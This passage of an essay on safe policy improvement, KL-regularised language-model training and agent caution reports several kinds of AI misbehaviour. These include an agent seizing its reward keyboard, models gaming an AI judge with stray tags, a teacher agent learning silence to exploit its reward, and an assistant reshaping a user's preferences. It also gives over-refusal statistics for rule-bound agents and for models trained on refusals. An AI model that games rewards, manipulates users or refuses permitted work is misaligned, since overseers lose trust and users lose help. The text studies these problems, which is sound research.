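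For a very capable agent, this drawback may be worth accepting. Cohen and Hutter discuss an agent that could take over the keyboard on which people enter its rewards. An ordinary agent that is unsure whether its reward is the number typed or the satisfaction of the people typing might seize the keyboard to find out. A pessimistic agent that takes both possibilities seriously would see little value in doing so, because it would make the people unhappy and their satisfaction might be its reward. Cohen and Hutter present this as an informal argument, not a proof.

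The agent can outperform its mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that it defers to the mentor less and less often. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin at every step, and the agent earns 1 for heads and 0.5 for tails. The mentor averages 0.75, but the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, at any level of pessimism. Cohen and Hutter also suspect that people often miss patterns that the evidence makes 99% certain, and that a 99% pessimistic agent could use those patterns.

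But in the coin example, the mentor was already choosing heads half the time. The agent improves by choosing better among things the mentor already does, much as the offline agent improves within what its records cover. Cohen and Hutter show that, under similar conditions, the chance that the agent ever takes an action the mentor would never take goes to zero as β approaches 1. The agent is also guaranteed to match the mentor only eventually, not by any particular time, and the full agent would need far too much computation to build. And as the agent defers less often, the doctor gets fewer chances to try a new treatment on its behalf.

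## When can an agent tied to an existing policy improve on it?

Designers can also tie an agent to a reference policy, one already in use. Safe policy improvement requires that a new policy, with high probability, does no worse than the reference policy. In the clinic example, the reference policy is the doctors' current practice of giving the new treatment to one patient in 401. How far an agent can improve on a reference policy depends largely on how good that policy is and whether it ever varied.

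### Copying the old policy where records are few

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) proposed a rule known as SPIBB, which counts how often each action appears in the records for each state. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy takes that action with the same probability as the reference policy. All the remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold.

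Suppose the threshold is 50 patients. Only 25 have received the new treatment, so the agent keeps giving it to one patient in 401. The rest get the standard treatment, the only option with enough records, so the agent's policy is the same as the doctors'. The agent can improve on the doctors only if they have used another treatment often enough. Suppose they have also given an alternative treatment to 2,000 patients.

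| Treatment | Patients | Recovery rate | Old share | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10,000 | 60% | 83.2% | 0% |
| Alternative | 2,000 | 70% | 16.6% | 99.8% |
| New | 25 | 80% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The overall recovery rate rises from about 62% to 70%, while the most promising treatment stays where it was.

The threshold depends only on the number of records, not on the results. In the clinic with two treatments, a new treatment that had cured all 49 patients who received it would keep its tiny share, while one that had cured 31 out of 50 would replace the standard treatment entirely.

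As with Cheng and colleagues' method, the agent still gathers some evidence by copying past practice, and the new treatment would reach the threshold after about 10,000 more recorded patients. But if no doctor had ever used the treatment, its probability under past practice would be zero, so an agent copying past practice would never use it, however many patients were recorded.

Laroche and colleagues also tested a variant that may lower the share of a rarely used action but not raise it. The variant did better in most of their tests, although their guarantee doesn't cover it. In the clinic, it would drop the new treatment if the first 25 patients had done badly, and nobody would find out whether those results were bad luck. Laroche and colleagues acknowledge that the variant may be worse when an agent learns from several rounds of data.

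A softer rule, from *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019), avoids the sudden jump at the threshold by giving the agent a budget of possible error, ε, in each state. Changing an action's probability uses up some of the budget, and changes to rare actions use more. Under the paper's formula for the error at 95% confidence, moving a share m of patients from the standard treatment to the new one uses up about 0.62m. A budget of 0.1 would therefore let the clinic give the new treatment to about 16% of its patients. The clinic would have 25 more results for the new treatment after roughly 150 patients instead of 10,000.

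### How much the guarantee promises

The guarantee for SPIBB is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's value is no lower than the reference policy's value minus a slack ζ:

ζ = (4V / (1 − γ)) · √( (2/N) · ln(2SA · 2^S / δ) ) − estimated gain

N is the threshold, V is the largest possible total reward, γ is the discount factor, and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The estimated gain is how much better the new policy looks in the records. If this gain exceeds the first term, ζ is negative and the guarantee implies a real improvement. Otherwise, improvement is not certain, as *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

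For the clinic with two treatments, take one state, two actions, V = 1, γ = 0 and δ = 0.05. With a threshold of 50 patients, the first term is 1.8. Recovery rates can't differ by more than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing, even though the agent has copied the doctors exactly and the true loss is zero. The threshold would have to be about 65,000 patients to bring the first term down to 5 percentage points. Neither treatment has that many patients, so the agent would again copy the doctors.

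Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, similarly found in their tests that such bounds become useful only with huge amounts of data. They also showed that the softer rule is not provably safe, as had been claimed, and developed stricter versions that are provably safe. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) reduces the need for data by using what designers already know about how the environment works. In practice, the support for SPIBB still comes more from experiments than from its bound.

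### Strong and weak reference policies

In the first experiment, the agent had to reach the far corner of a grid of 25 squares, but it moved in the intended direction only 75% of the time. The reference policy had a value of 0.4, and the best possible policy had a value of 0.6. Laroche and colleagues repeated the test 100,000 times with fresh data and looked at the worst 1% of runs as well as the average.

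Ordinary learning improved on the reference policy on average but fairly often produced a disastrous policy. The reference policy took some actions so rarely that even large datasets recorded them only once or twice, and lucky results misled the learner. SPIBB did at least as well as the reference policy in nearly every setting, except with very small datasets and a low threshold. A method that maximised worst-case performance learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where records were plentiful, instead of pursuing the goal. Tying the agent to a working policy therefore hindered it less here than pessimism alone did.

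Laroche and colleagues then generated random environments with 50 states and varied the quality of the reference policy. When it was close to the best policy, only the SPIBB methods were safe in the worst runs. When it was barely better than acting at random, copying it gave very little protection because it was easy to beat. In that case, ordinary learning did better on average and in the worst runs, and SPIBB was too conservative until the datasets grew.

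Often nobody has written the reference policy down. Doctors' records show what they did, but not how likely they were to do something else. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate those probabilities from the records. Using an estimate adds an error to the guarantee. The error shrinks as the number of complete case histories grows, but no choice of threshold can remove it. For the clinic, with a further δ of 0.05 for the estimate, the error is about 6 percentage points.

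The idea was tested on a simulated helicopter that had to fly towards a corner of a field without going too fast. The table shows how often the new policy beat the true reference policy across 1,000 datasets of each size.

| Method | 3,000 recorded steps | 10,000 recorded steps |
|---|---|---|
| SPIBB, reference policy known | 92.8% | 99.2% |
| SPIBB, reference policy estimated by a neural network | 58.2% | 97.3% |
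| Softer rule, reference policy known | 99.0% | 100% |
| Softer rule, reference policy estimated by a neural network | 76.0% | 99.6% |
| Ordinary deep learning method | 0.1% | 7.6% |

With 10,000 steps of data, SPIBB did almost as well when it had to estimate the reference policy as when it was given the policy. With 3,000, SPIBB with an estimated policy only about matched the reference policy on average. These are good results for so little data, but the reference policy was a half-trained program that chose its actions somewhat randomly, so the data covered a range of actions. Records from a hospital with a strict protocol would contain a much narrower range.

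Designers can also let the reference policy change as the agent learns. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) keeps each update close to the current policy instead of the original one, so that small safe steps can add up to a large change. Its agent gathers new experience as it goes. If the agent had only fixed records, updating the reference policy would defeat its purpose, because, as Nadjahi and colleagues note, the agent would end up with the same policy as ordinary learning.

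### A budget for experiments

An agent that is allowed to experiment can collect the missing evidence itself, as long as somebody limits the losses. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) imagine a company, Zonlex, whose manager suspects that a different web page would earn more. Standard learning algorithms experiment wildly at first, but Zonlex cannot afford to let its revenue fall more than 10% below the current level at any point.

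This is a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among several options and sees only the result of the one it chose. A conservative bandit must also satisfy this constraint at every round t:

total expected reward so far ≥ (1 − α) · μ₀ · t

Here μ₀ is the average reward of the existing option, and α is the share of it that the learner may lose. In each round, the algorithm picks the option with the highest plausible value. Before trying that option, it checks whether the constraint would still hold if every uncertain option were as bad as the evidence allows. If not, it uses the existing option, which adds αμ₀ to a reserve.

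Suppose the clinic ran this algorithm from scratch, with a standard recovery rate of 0.6 and α = 10%. Its average recovery rate must stay at or above 0.54. Each patient on the standard treatment adds 0.06 to the reserve, and a patient on an untested treatment, who might have no chance of recovery, uses up 0.54. The clinic can therefore try the new treatment on one patient in ten. The pessimistic agent in the earlier example lacked 16 patients, and this clinic could try the treatment on that many within its first 160 patients. At α = 1%, it could try the treatment on only one patient in a hundred, so reaching 16 would take 1,600 patients. The clinic can try the treatment more often once the results rule out the worst possibilities.

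Wu and colleagues measure the cost as total regret compared with always using the best option. They prove that, with high probability, the constraint holds throughout and the regret is at most of the order of:

√(nKL) + KL / (αμ₀)

There are n rounds and K alternatives, and L grows only logarithmically with n. The first term is what a learner would lose without the constraint, so the second is the extra loss from the constraint. Cutting α from 10% to 1% makes that extra loss ten times as large, but it barely grows with time, so it matters less the longer the run. Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case, even if it has to satisfy the constraint only at the end.

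In the simulations, the existing option had an average reward of 0.5, one alternative averaged 0.6 and three averaged 0.4. With α at 10%, the constrained learner eventually did nearly as well as the unconstrained one. A simpler approach, which uses the existing option until it has accumulated enough reward to experiment freely, has a much worse guarantee because the constraint multiplies its regret instead of adding to it.

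How much an agent loses by waiting depends on the reference policy. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to sequences of decisions. Each time the agent falls back on the reference policy, it loses the difference in value between that policy and the best one. This loss is almost zero when the reference policy is nearly perfect and grows as the policy gets worse.

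The exact form of the constraint also matters. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires every choice, not just the running total, to earn at least 1 − α of the existing policy's reward. A clinic under that rule could never try a treatment it knew nothing about, because earlier gains could not offset a bad result for the first patient. The paper's learner can still explore because its options share features, so results from one option provide information about others. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that nobody can guarantee actual rewards at least as high as the reference policy would have earned. Luck alone can make a better treatment do worse for a while, so the guarantees apply to expected rewards.

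### A risk score that never varied

Public rules often leave no variation to learn from. In the United States, some judges receive recommendations from a risk score when deciding whether to release arrested people before trial. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) studies one such score, the Public Safety Assessment, using a field experiment that randomized whether the judge saw its output. The paper's 2021 draft uses 1,891 cases.

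The instrument includes a flag that warns of violent crime. It adds up points for factors such as a current violent charge and past convictions, and raises the flag when the total reaches four. The rule is deterministic, so everyone with five points gets a flag. Cases in which judges saw no output help, but they do not show how a judge would respond to an explicit "no flag" for such a person, so SPIBB would copy the rule forever.

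Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that outcomes can't change too abruptly from one kind of case to the next, which lets them estimate a range of plausible results for recommendations that nobody has tried. They then choose the rule with the best worst-case result relative to the existing rule, which limits the probability of making things worse.

As a made-up example, suppose 5% of people with three points, who never get a flag, are arrested for a new violent crime, and that without a flag this rate rises by at most 3 percentage points for each extra point. The rate without a flag would then be at most 8% for people with four points and 11% for people with five. If the recorded rates with a flag are 6% and 7%, removing it would add at most 2 and 4 percentage points, respectively.

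Whether the safe rule removes the flag depends on how bad a violent crime is compared with a flag, which can lead to months in jail. In this example, the rule drops the flag at four points if a crime counts for less than 50 flags, and at five points if it counts for less than 25. Otherwise it matches the old rule. With no assumption about how fast the rate can rise, it would keep the flag for almost any value above one flag per crime.

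The safe rule departs from the existing one when the cost of a violent crime is fairly low relative to that of a flag, and falls back to it as that cost or the required level of confidence rises, so there is no single figure for how often it departs. Ben-Michael and colleagues derived new rules that are as simple as the old ones and could improve outcomes overall at a lower cost. An agent could not achieve this by copying the existing rules, but the improvement depends on an assumption that cannot be fully tested from the records.

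### Who pays for the old policy's mistakes

The guarantee in the pre-trial case covers the average over all cases, so a new rule could satisfy it while making things worse for a group such as young defendants, as long as others gained enough. Conservative bandits similarly let gains in some rounds offset losses in others. Zonlex can make up the revenue it loses to a bad web page the next day. But if a clinic tries a bad treatment, the patient may die, and the other patients' recoveries that fill the reserve can't undo that.

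Harm that the old policy already causes does not violate the guarantee, which only requires the new policy to be no worse than the old one. If the existing flag keeps people in jail who would have harmed nobody, continuing to jail them counts as safe. In *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025), the learner abstains when it is unsure, and the old policy decides those cases. In the paper's tests, the chance of returning a policy worse than the old one stayed at or below 5%. Returning the old policy when a better one existed did not count as a mistake, though the paper separately reports how often the method found an improvement. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) applies the same kind of fallback to language models.

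This asymmetry hinders small improvements most. By a standard calculation, a trial needs about 62 patients on each treatment to have an 80% chance of confirming a rise in recovery from 60% to 80%, at a 5% error rate. Confirming a rise from 60% to 62% takes about 7,400 patients on each. The smaller improvement would still mean 200 more recoveries a year in a clinic that treats 10,000 people annually, but the clinic would forgo them until it had the evidence.

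Defenders of these methods reply that agents would not be deployed without a guarantee. Daoudi and colleagues call guarantees on the learning process a precondition for using such agents in the real world, and *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) calls the lack of them a major obstacle. Laroche and colleagues add that a bad update can do damage for a long time, since a company may be unable to patch thousands of devices quickly and the results of a medical treatment may take years to appear. On this view, critics should compare the cautious learner with no learner at all, since Zonlex's manager would never have allowed an unconstrained algorithm to run on the website.

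This is a good argument for the conservative bandit, which limits the manager's losses and still finds the better page. The argument is weaker for an agent that copies an unvarying policy, because deploying that agent changes nothing. A hospital that insists on a guarantee could still set α at 1% and let one patient in a hundred, with their consent, try the new treatment.

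## Do language models inherit a preference for the status quo?

Chatbots are probably the most widely used agents that developers tie to a reference policy. A language model first learns to predict text that people have written. Developers then train it further by reinforcement learning, and many penalise it for drifting from the model they started with, called the reference model. Because the reference model learned from past text, the penalty could keep the new model close to old answers. A model can also learn to favour inaction from examples of refusals or from its developer's rules. This bias matters more now that language models delete files and send emails.

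### The price of a rare answer

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual form of the penalty. Training maximises:

average reward − β · KL(new model, reference model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model has drifted. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for an answer, averaged over the new model's answers. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, as λ does in an impact penalty. The penalty is meant to stop the model from exploiting errors in a reward learned from human ratings.

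*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that maximises this sum. The new probability of each answer is proportional to:

reference probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose a model can answer a question in two ways. The usual answer has a reference probability of 0.99 and a reward of 0.5, while a novel answer has a reference probability of 0.01 and a reward of 1.0. At β = 0.5, the formula gives the usual answer a weight of 0.99 × e¹ = 2.69 and the novel one a weight of 0.01 × e² = 0.074. The new model therefore gives the novel answer 2.7% of the time, although that answer has twice the reward. At β = 0.1, it gives the novel answer 60% of the time.

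Giving the novel answer 60% of the time raises the average reward by about 0.3 and causes a drift of about 2.1. The penalty for that drift is 1.05 at β = 0.5, far more than the gain, but only 0.21 at β = 0.1.

The extra reward an answer needs to make up for being rare rises slowly, by 2.3β for each tenfold drop in its reference probability. This makes the penalty more flexible than SPIBB, which ignores the results of any action with too few records. But an answer with a reference probability of exactly 0 keeps a probability of 0, whatever its reward.

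Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that ordinary language models almost never give a possible answer a probability of exactly zero. The practical obstacle is that training can reward only answers the model produces. If the right answer has a one-in-a-million chance on each attempt and the model makes 16 attempts per batch, that answer will appear in about one batch in 62,500.

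The penalty for departing from the reference model preserves that model's tendencies, whether or not they favour the existing state of the world. If developers had trained the reference model mostly on reformers' pamphlets, the new model would incur little penalty for recommending reform and a larger one for defending the current law.

### Moving the reference point

Developers can also make the current model the new reference model and continue training. In the example, each round at β = 0.5 multiplies the odds of the novel answer by e, or about 2.7.

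| Rounds completed | Share of novel answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 6.9% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 4 | 36% |
| 5 | 60% |

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that the best policy after i rounds is the same as after one round at β/i. Five rounds at β = 0.5 therefore end where a single round at β = 0.1 would. Each round looks as cautious as the first, but together they allow a large departure from the original model.

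In practice, resets and a weaker penalty can give different results. When the researchers trained four models to summarise online posts, resets beat the ordinary fixed penalty for three of them and about matched it for the fourth. For one small model, resets beat every value in a range of fixed values of β. That model's win rate against reference summaries was 62% with the fixed penalty and 78% with resets. The researchers think that long rounds lead the model to settings where small changes barely affect the reward, and that the learned reward is more accurate there. In a broader test of following instructions, resets slightly helped the smallest of three models and did not help the other two.

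The same researchers tested the ordinary penalty and gradient regularization on school maths problems. Gradient regularization steers training directly towards those flatter settings without tying the model to a reference. Either a program or another language model judged each answer. The table shows the percentage of test problems that the small model (0.5 billion parameters) and the larger one (1.5 billion) got right.

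| Training | Small model, program checks | Larger model, program checks | Small model, AI judge | Larger model, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| Reference-model penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

When a program checked the answers, the penalty limited the small model's improvement and made almost no difference to the larger one. When a model could fool the judge, for instance with stray brackets and web-page tags, the penalty helped much more. Without it, the larger model ended training far worse than it started.

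Some developers have therefore dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, sets the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0. Others keep the penalty because it makes training more stable.

### Going beyond the base model

Even without a penalty, a model may stay close to what it could already do. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or mostly makes it use its old ones more reliably. The usual test compares the trained model with its base model, the version before this training. Both models try each problem many times, and the researchers count the problems each solves at least once. If the base model catches up after enough tries, most of the improvement may come from abilities it already had.

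ProRL, a training method from 2025, combines very long training with a penalty for diverging from a reference model and periodic resets of that reference. Its developers argued that it lets a model solve some problems that the base model could not solve even with many attempts. Wu and colleagues, who include four of those developers, tested ProRL models with up to thousands of tries per question. The second version solved 48 questions that the base model had failed but failed 175 that the base model had solved. Both models solved another 2,388.

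Training made the model much more reliable. On a hard graph-colouring task, its first attempt was right 12% of the time before training and 96% after, though both the original and trained models solved every problem when given 2,048 attempts. Total losses outnumbered total gains for every trained model that Wu and colleagues studied.

The penalty is probably not the main cause of these losses. Wu and colleagues also trained one model in two ways on the same maths dataset. With DAPO, a reinforcement learning method that normally has no reference-model penalty, the model lost more questions than it gained on four of six tests. With supervised fine-tuning, in which the model copies example solutions, it gained at least as many as it lost on all six. A model rewarded for its own successes seems to settle on a few of them, whereas outside examples can widen its range.

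Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, found a similar narrowing in agents that use tools over many steps. They compared 14 base models with their trained versions on three tests, allowing up to 128 tries per task. In 36 of the 42 comparisons, the base model gained more from repeated attempts than its trained version did.

In a simulated online shop, a base model with 31 billion parameters solved 88% of tasks at least once in 128 tries, while the trained version solved 56%. But the trained version solved 26% of tasks on every try, and the base model solved none that reliably. The trained model is the better choice for someone who needs a good result on the first try, but a scientist who can check 128 ideas and needs only one to work may do better with the base model. In this comparison, Oh and colleagues switched off the trained models' extended reasoning, which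 may have held them back.

The best evidence that training can create new methods comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, by Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026). They trained a small model from scratch on puzzles about replacing strings of symbols according to fixed rules, so they knew everything it had seen. They then gave it problems whose ordinary solutions were too long for the space allowed. The base model solved none of the 32 hardest in 1,024 tries each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems of this kind within 16 tries by combining several rules into valid shortcuts it had never seen.

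Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with a pretrained language model that simplified logic circuits. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 57 of 160 over-length problems within 16 tries. Before it, the model rarely solved any in 1,024 tries. The trained model also used one type of shortcut that no training problem had required. But in the symbol puzzles, shortcuts emerged reliably only if the earlier training had already combined the basic steps.

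Two other papers report new abilities. In *KARL* (2026), a trained search agent did better in two attempts than its base model did in sixteen. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to partly trained models, before they had copied any worked solutions, and success rose both on the first try and over 32 tries. These are fairly small numbers of tries, but a base model sometimes overtakes its trained version only after hundreds. Over very large numbers of tries, though, a test that checks only the final answer will accept some lucky guesses. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns against treating success over many tries as a perfect measure of what a base model can do.

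### When the tie is too loose

The reference-model penalty can hold back a good new answer and still fail to prevent a bad one. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers would like to keep a model close to what people they trust would do, but the reference model only predicts what those people would do, and a careful predictor cannot rule out much in an unfamiliar situation.

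Suppose a doctor would never prescribe a certain drug, but the reference model gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. An agent that always prescribes the drug has an infinite KL divergence from the doctor, but its divergence from the reference model is only ln 1,000, or about 6.9, and a large enough reward will outweigh the penalty for that.

Cohen and colleagues prove a general result for an idealised predictor. Once something unprecedented has happened, an agent can switch to pursuing almost the highest possible reward while incurring only a modest penalty. The upper limit on that penalty depends mainly on how simple the event and the reward are to describe. More data about trusted people barely helps, because simple events without precedent keep happening.

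They tested part of the argument by training a language model to play a teacher, with a reward for positive feeling in a simulated student's replies. They capped the total drift over each conversation at 10 or 20. The agent learned to say nothing. The student often said nothing in return, and the reward program scored an empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. Most of the drift came in the first few exchanges, and staying silent after that added almost none.

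A drift of 10 corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the untrained teacher above the agent with the cap of 10 in 85% of cases. The agent learned to do nothing even though it was penalized for departing from active teaching.

The penalty can discourage good answers and permit bad ones because it depends on how probable an answer is under the reference model, regardless of the answer's quality. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), discussing cheating on automatically checked tasks, notes that the penalty limits how far a model moves from the reference model but not in which direction. If the reference model rarely cheats and the new model stays close to it, the new model will rarely cheat either.

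Cohen and colleagues propose replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The reference model would then give each action the lowest probability that any of several plausible models of the trusted person assigns to it. Suppose three models of the doctor assign the drug probabilities of 5%, 1% and 0%, and assign the rest to the standard treatment. The drug then gets 0% and the standard treatment gets 95%. The missing 5% is the probability that the agent does neither and asks for help.

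This would guarantee that the agent is constrained at least as tightly as if it were tied to the doctor herself, provided the models considered include an accurate one of her. It would also rule out any treatment she might never use, however good, unless the agent asked and she approved it. Cohen and colleagues accept that this constraint could limit what a superhuman system achieves, and they know of no practical way to build the cautious predictor at full scale.

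### Advice to leave things alone

A model could favour the status quo more directly by advising people not to act. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested this in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, using models from the GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 families. In their first study, the models and a representative sample of 285 Americans responded to 22 realistic dilemmas. Some involved a conflict between self-interest and the common good, and others were about whether to break a moral rule for a better overall result. The researchers asked each model either to advise someone or to answer as a participant would.

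In the second kind of dilemma, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. They also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, both biases persisted when the researchers reworded the dilemmas in logically equivalent ways, while people's answers stayed fairly stable. The biases also appeared in everyday dilemmas from the online forum Reddit, such as whether to help a roommate.

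The two biases are easy to confuse. Suppose a nurse wonders whether to report a colleague's mistake. A model answers "yes" to "Should I report her?" 30% of the time and "no" to "Should I keep quiet?" 60% of the time. Both answers favor reporting, so the model recommends it 45% of the time on average across the two wordings. Someone who tried only the first wording would think the model much more passive than it is.

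Cheung and colleagues also compared models with and without chatbot fine-tuning, and concluded that the biases probably come from the fine-tuning. If so, the models did not simply inherit their caution from human writing, and keeping them closer to their versions from before fine-tuning should make them less cautious.

Another test suggests that the leaning varies with the model and the dilemma. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* put two trolley problems to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-mini, 1,000 times each. When the user could save more people by pulling a lever to divert a runaway trolley, GPT-4o answered "yes" 41.5% of the time and o1-mini 99.2%. When saving them meant pushing a man to his death, the figures were 0% and 40.1%. Models may have absorbed a standard answer to such famous problems, so Cheung and colleagues' everyday cases are probably a better guide to ordinary advice.

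Small changes in format can also affect the result. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers. All these tests used models from before 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated Cheung and colleagues' comparison with current ones.

### What developers ask of their models

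An agent that acts on a user's behalf also follows rules its developer has written. In the late 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to limit side effects, prefer easily reversed steps, and tell the user about serious side effects in advance. Anthropic similarly asked for special caution before destructive actions in the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, because that is when a pause for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

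Both companies recognized that waiting has drawbacks. OpenAI asked its models to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the burden of another question. Anthropic was more explicit and described excessive caution as a risk just as real as causing harm. It suggested that during a long task Claude should look for ways to keep working while it waits for an answer, for instance by making choices that people can see and reverse.

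Both companies restricted help that nobody had requested. OpenAI told its models not to adopt goals of their own, such as enforcing the law. Anthropic told Claude to take special responsibility for not causing harm, but to step in only within narrow limits to prevent harm that nobody had asked it to address. Both documents therefore set a default close to the no-op for matters outside the task.

But a language model, unlike Alice's robot, can mention what it notices. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks Claude to fix a bug, and Claude finds others along the way. Claude should point them out but need not fix them. A robot that followed this rule would tell Alice about her wobbly table, and she could then ask it to mend the table. The rule leaves the decision with her and takes only a moment of her attention. It works less well when an agent runs overnight and nobody reads its messages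 until morning.

### What caution costs in finished work

Dai and Wang (2026), in *AGENTGUARD*, measured the drawbacks of cautious rules for a coding agent. They derived 15 rules from 461 records of earlier agents' mistakes. Each rule specifies a situation, an action to avoid, any exceptions, and a safe alternative. For example, an agent whose code fails a test should fix the code rather than weaken the test, unless the user has asked for a change to the test.

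They then gave Claude Code, running the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, 100 multi-step tasks. Each task combined legitimate work with one trap, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. The agent did each task three times with the rules and three times without.

| Share of 300 runs | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Did something improper | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Handled the trap correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
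| Finished all the legitimate work | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Refused or dropped legitimate work unnecessarily | 0% | 19.3% |
| Succeeded in every respect | 21.7% | 35.0% |

The fall in finished work from 49% to 42% could be due to chance, but the rise in unnecessary refusals is too large to be. Reviewers judged that the rules had prevented improper behaviour in 129 runs, and in 100 of those no legitimate work was lost. The reviewers could tell which runs had used the rules, which may have influenced their judgments.

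On these tasks, the rules were worth having unless an unnecessary refusal was more than twice as bad as an improper action. But ordinary work contains fewer traps. An improper action would have to be about nine times as bad as an unnecessary refusal to justify the rules if only one task in twenty had a trap, the rules prevented improper actions only in those tasks, and unnecessary refusals were as common as they were here. That might be true of deleting a customer database, but probably not of editing the wrong comment in a file. Dai and Wang's results don't show how often the rules would interrupt work without traps.

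A narrower approach is to label each tool by what it does. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) sort the tools in their simulated office and shop into four groups: those that only calculate, those that only read, those that make changes the agent can correct later, and those that make changes nobody can undo. The agent must ask for confirmation only before using a tool from the last group. They judge reversibility by the consequences, so sending an email counts as irreversible because the recipient may have read it, even though it only adds a message to the mailbox. A penalty for lost options would penalize sending the email for this reason only if its description of the world included what people know.

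Training on examples from this simulation raised one small model's success rate from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of tasks. In the shop, whose tools it had never seen, its success rate rose from 74% to 83%. But the habit of asking for confirmation carried over only partly to new tools. Kovalenko and Redchych found that a model that never saw the labels had learned to ask for confirmation based on particular tool names. Writing the labels into the tool descriptions helped only a little.

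They also found a clear case of a model learning inaction from its data. Public datasets for training tool-using models contain many stock refusals. After a small model was trained on these datasets, its accuracy on one part of a standard tool-use test fell from 88.0% to 31.4% because it had learned not to use its tools. Its scores on tasks like those in the simulation were still almost perfect, so the developers could easily have missed the problem. Removing the refusals brought accuracy on the standard test back to 84.8%.

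### Putting things right afterwards

An agent that can repair its mistakes has less need to avoid every risk. The stepwise inaction baseline gives an agent no reason to repair them, and a fixed starting-state baseline can lead it to undo too much. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how people want agents to repair harm instead.

In one example, an agent installs a software update that turns out to be malicious, and the computer joins an attack on other machines. The agent could disconnect the computer and stop the harmful program, which is fast but may not remove everything malicious. It could restore the whole system from its last trusted backup, which comes closest to returning to a baseline but would erase any work done since. Or it could wipe the disk, reinstall everything and change every password.

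Li and colleagues collected 1,130 comparisons between pairs of recovery plans. People generally preferred quick, targeted repairs to thorough ones, even when the thorough plan would do more to prevent a recurrence. Their priorities also depended on the situation. In mental health support scenarios, for example, they gave more weight to good communication and respect for the user's choices.

The researchers trained a program on these judgments to choose among an agent's recovery plans, and tested it on 50 damaged computer set-ups. Human judges rated the results 120 Elo points above those of the same agent without the program, equivalent to preferring them in about two of every three comparisons. They rated them 45 points above those of an agent that chose plans using a written list of criteria, equivalent to preferring them in about 56% of comparisons.

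In the tests, the agent had already been told that it had done harm, but an agent working alone may not notice. People also disagreed about what counts as a good repair. When two of them rated the same pair of plans, their agreement was only slightly better than chance (0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

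## What if the agent can change what people want?

Many chatbots are rewarded based on human ratings, but a chatbot that talks to someone every day can change what that person would rate highly. The status quo is then the person's own values, and designers have to decide which version of those values the agent should serve.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Some time afterwards, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may have learned that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up content, but she might have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help.

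### A reward that moves

In this model, a person has a cognitive state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's actions can change θ as well as the world. Each θ has its own reward function, which can score any action, including one the agent took while the person was in a different state.

An agent influences someone if the person's preferences follow a different course from the one they would have followed under the inaction policy:

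P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | agent's policy) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | inaction policy)

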